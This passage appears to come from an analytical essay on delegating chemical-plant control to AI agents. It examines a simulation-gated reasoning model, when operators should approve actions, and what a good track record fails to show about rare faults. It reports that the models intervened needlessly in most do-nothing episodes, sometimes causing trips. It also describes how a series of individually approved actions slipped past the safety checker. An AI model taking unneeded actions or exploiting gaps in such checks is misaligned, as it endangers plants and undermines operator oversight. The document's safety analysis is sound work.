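It can't move a valve directly, unlike the agent in Yokkaichi.

A separate program checks whether the action is within its limits and whether enough time has passed since the last one. If the action changes a setpoint or a protective function, the program also simulates the next six hours twice, with and without the action. It rejects the action if the plant trips only in the simulation with the action, or if it trips more than six minutes sooner with the action than without it. It also rejects actions that reduce the pressure or temperature margin too far. After a rejection, the model receives the reasons and can try once more.

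With this arrangement, the plant stayed within its hard limits in all 39 episodes, compared with 24 under basic regulatory control. Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise. The 24 episodes called for no action or only a change in product quality, so basic control was bound to stay within the limits. The whole improvement comes from the other 15 episodes, which were safety-critical.

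| System | Safety-critical episodes within limits | Faults diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic regulatory control | 0 of 15 | – |
| Engineered advanced control | 15 of 15 | – |
| Fixed rule table | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Reasoning model | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The rule table used the same summary, list of actions and checks as the model. It follows simple rules, such as cutting production when the pressure is critical, and kept the plant running just as well as the model did. So did the engineered control, which has the two protective functions switched on from the start. Basic control has the same functions but leaves them off. The test therefore showed that the model can switch on the right existing function, but did not show that it can devise a remedy. Alhazmi acknowledges this and notes that situations without a prepared remedy would be a harder test.

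The safety-critical scenarios are also similar to one another, since four of the five involve the same imbalance between the reactants, at different severities or production rates or with another disturbance. Alhazmi's comparison with basic control has a p-value of 0.00006, but this assumes that the 15 episodes are independent. The same test gives 0.06 if each scenario counts only once.

### Whether the model needed to act alone

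The model beat the rules most clearly on diagnosis, although the scoring was generous. The system could call the model up to twelve times in an episode, and Alhazmi counted the diagnosis as correct if the model got it right at least once. Its final diagnoses were less accurate. The rule table was scored the same way, so the model's lead is probably real. But an operator could use a good diagnosis in advisory mode, without giving the model any authority over the plant.

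An operator would also have had time to approve the action. In the scenario that Alhazmi describes in most detail, the first alarm sounds after 2.9 hours and the plant trips after about 6 hours under basic control. That leaves about three hours for approval, or well over two if the plant needs half an hour to respond. The study shows that a model can act without approval, but not that waiting for approval would have caused a trip.

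Asking might also have prevented some unnecessary actions. Alhazmi ran the experiment with three language models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 156 episodes. The models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes where the right decision was to do nothing. These interventions were usually harmless, but one caused a trip. Two other trips occurred, one after a wrong diagnosis and the other after a model abandoned a correct one.

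The simulation check had no effect on the main result. When Alhazmi removed it, and then all the other checks, the strongest configuration still kept the plant within its limits in all 39 episodes. Alhazmi takes this as evidence that the good decisions were the model's own. The main result also provides no evidence that the simulation check would stop a bad decision, because the check never rejected one.

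The trips with the other models suggest that the check has a serious gap. In two of the three trips, the agent took several actions that each passed the check but together drove a tank level to its limit. The simulator didn't include the actual disturbance, so its predictions were too optimistic. An operator's simulator would have the same problem in a real emergency.

Alhazmi didn't compare the model with operators. Since a short table of rules was enough to keep the plant running, a trained crew with hours to respond might well have managed it too. The model was also more cautious than the engineered control, feeding about 19% less of one reactant in the safety-critical episodes. An operator under pressure to maintain production might have made a different trade-off.

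### Conditions for delegation

If a plant does let an agent act alone, the most important condition is that the operator can reverse the action before it does serious harm. Suppose approval would come too late. If the diagnosis is right, acting at once prevents a trip that costs $T$. If it is wrong, acting causes damage that costs $W$. Acting is worthwhile if the probability $p$ that the diagnosis is right satisfies

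$$p > \frac{W}{T+W}.$$

In an invented example, a trip costs $100,000 and the right action prevents it. If a wrong action only wastes $5,000 of steam, the agent needs to be right in about 5% of cases to break even. If a wrong action can destroy a tank worth a million dollars, it needs to be right in about 91%. Plants can therefore let a mediocre agent take cheap, reversible actions without asking, but irreversible ones require high confidence in the diagnosis.

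Whether an action is reversible depends on how soon someone notices it. Suppose a faulty gauge makes the agent add nitrogen to a healthy methanol tank. At the highest flow the agent may use, the tank would reach its pressure limit in 40 minutes, so operators who check it every 20 minutes would have time to step in. If engineers doubled the maximum flow, the tank would reach its limit in less than 20 minutes, and the mistake might no longer be reversible.

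Engineers should also test the agent's limits without assuming that the agent will act sensibly. On a simulator, they can replace the agent with a program that searches for the most damaging sequence of permitted actions. If that program can trip the simulated plant, the limits are too loose, however well the agent has behaved so far. This test would also address the problem in Alhazmi's study, where actions that were acceptable one by one led to a trip. Passing the test doesn't guarantee safety, since Su and colleagues warn that an agent can satisfy its constraints in theory and violate them on the real system.

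The fallback has to work as soon as the agent stops. Google's fallback is a set of automatic rules, which should work as well after five years as on the first day. At Yokkaichi, the fallback is for operators to adjust the two valves by hand again. After four years, some operators will have had little practice and newer ones may have had none. The plant's staff say they can simply stop the AI if something goes wrong, but this remains true only if the operators regularly practise without it.

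The agent should first spend a period in advisory mode, as happened at both companies, so that operators can refuse a bad suggestion before it affects the equipment. Shadow mode is even safer but reveals less.

The record from advisory mode can make the agent look safer than it is. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 suggestions would cause harm, and the operators refuse 15 of those 20. The plant then records five harmful actions. If managers take five in 1,000 as the agent's rate of harm and let it act without asking, it will cause harm in 20. They need to examine the refused suggestions as well, for example by simulating what would have happened had the operators accepted them.

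A good record also applies only to the plant and the agent that produced it. After engineers retrain the agent, replace an important sensor or modify the equipment, the agent should go back to advisory mode until they have checked it again. Authority can differ from task to task, so a good record on one task doesn't justify more authority over another.

### Why a good record doesn't cover rare faults

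An agent that makes a round of adjustments every 15 minutes makes about 140,000 rounds in four years, which is strong evidence of how it performs on ordinary days. But if a particular fault occurs once every ten years on average, there is a 67% chance that it didn't occur in those four years, and the agent's record would then contain nothing about how it handles that fault.

Four years is a short time even for problems in general. If problems occur independently at a constant rate, four years without one shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. To show with the same confidence that serious problems occur less than once in 100 years, a plant would need 300 years without one. Results from many plants could be combined, but each plant has its own equipment and its own trained agent, so success at one is only partial evidence about another.

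Simulator exercises can include rare faults on purpose. If an agent handles 60 independently chosen faults without a failure, its true failure rate on faults of that kind is probably below 5%. With five faults, as in the safety-critical part of Alhazmi's study, the same calculation only puts the rate below 45%. Repeating an exercise with different measurement noise adds little evidence because the fault is the same. Exercises are also limited to faults that someone has thought of.

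A supporter of delegation could fairly object that operators aren't perfect safeguards, since they can't prove their reliability in rare faults either. Plants let operators decide even when they may be seeing a fault for the first time. But operators can get information that the agent lacks, and they can decide that none of the procedures fit. An agent that has learned from ordinary operation may respond to an unfamiliar fault as if it were a familiar one.

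If the agent is restricted to familiar conditions, the operator gets the plant back when it is hardest to understand. If the agent has run the column for months and hands over control 80 seconds before a trip, the operator formally has the final decision but little chance to make a considered one. The agent should hand over as soon as conditions begin to look unfamiliar. If even that would be too late, the options left are a tested holding action, such as a limited cut in feed, or an early shutdown. Engineers should choose between them in advance, with the operators who will have to deal with the result.
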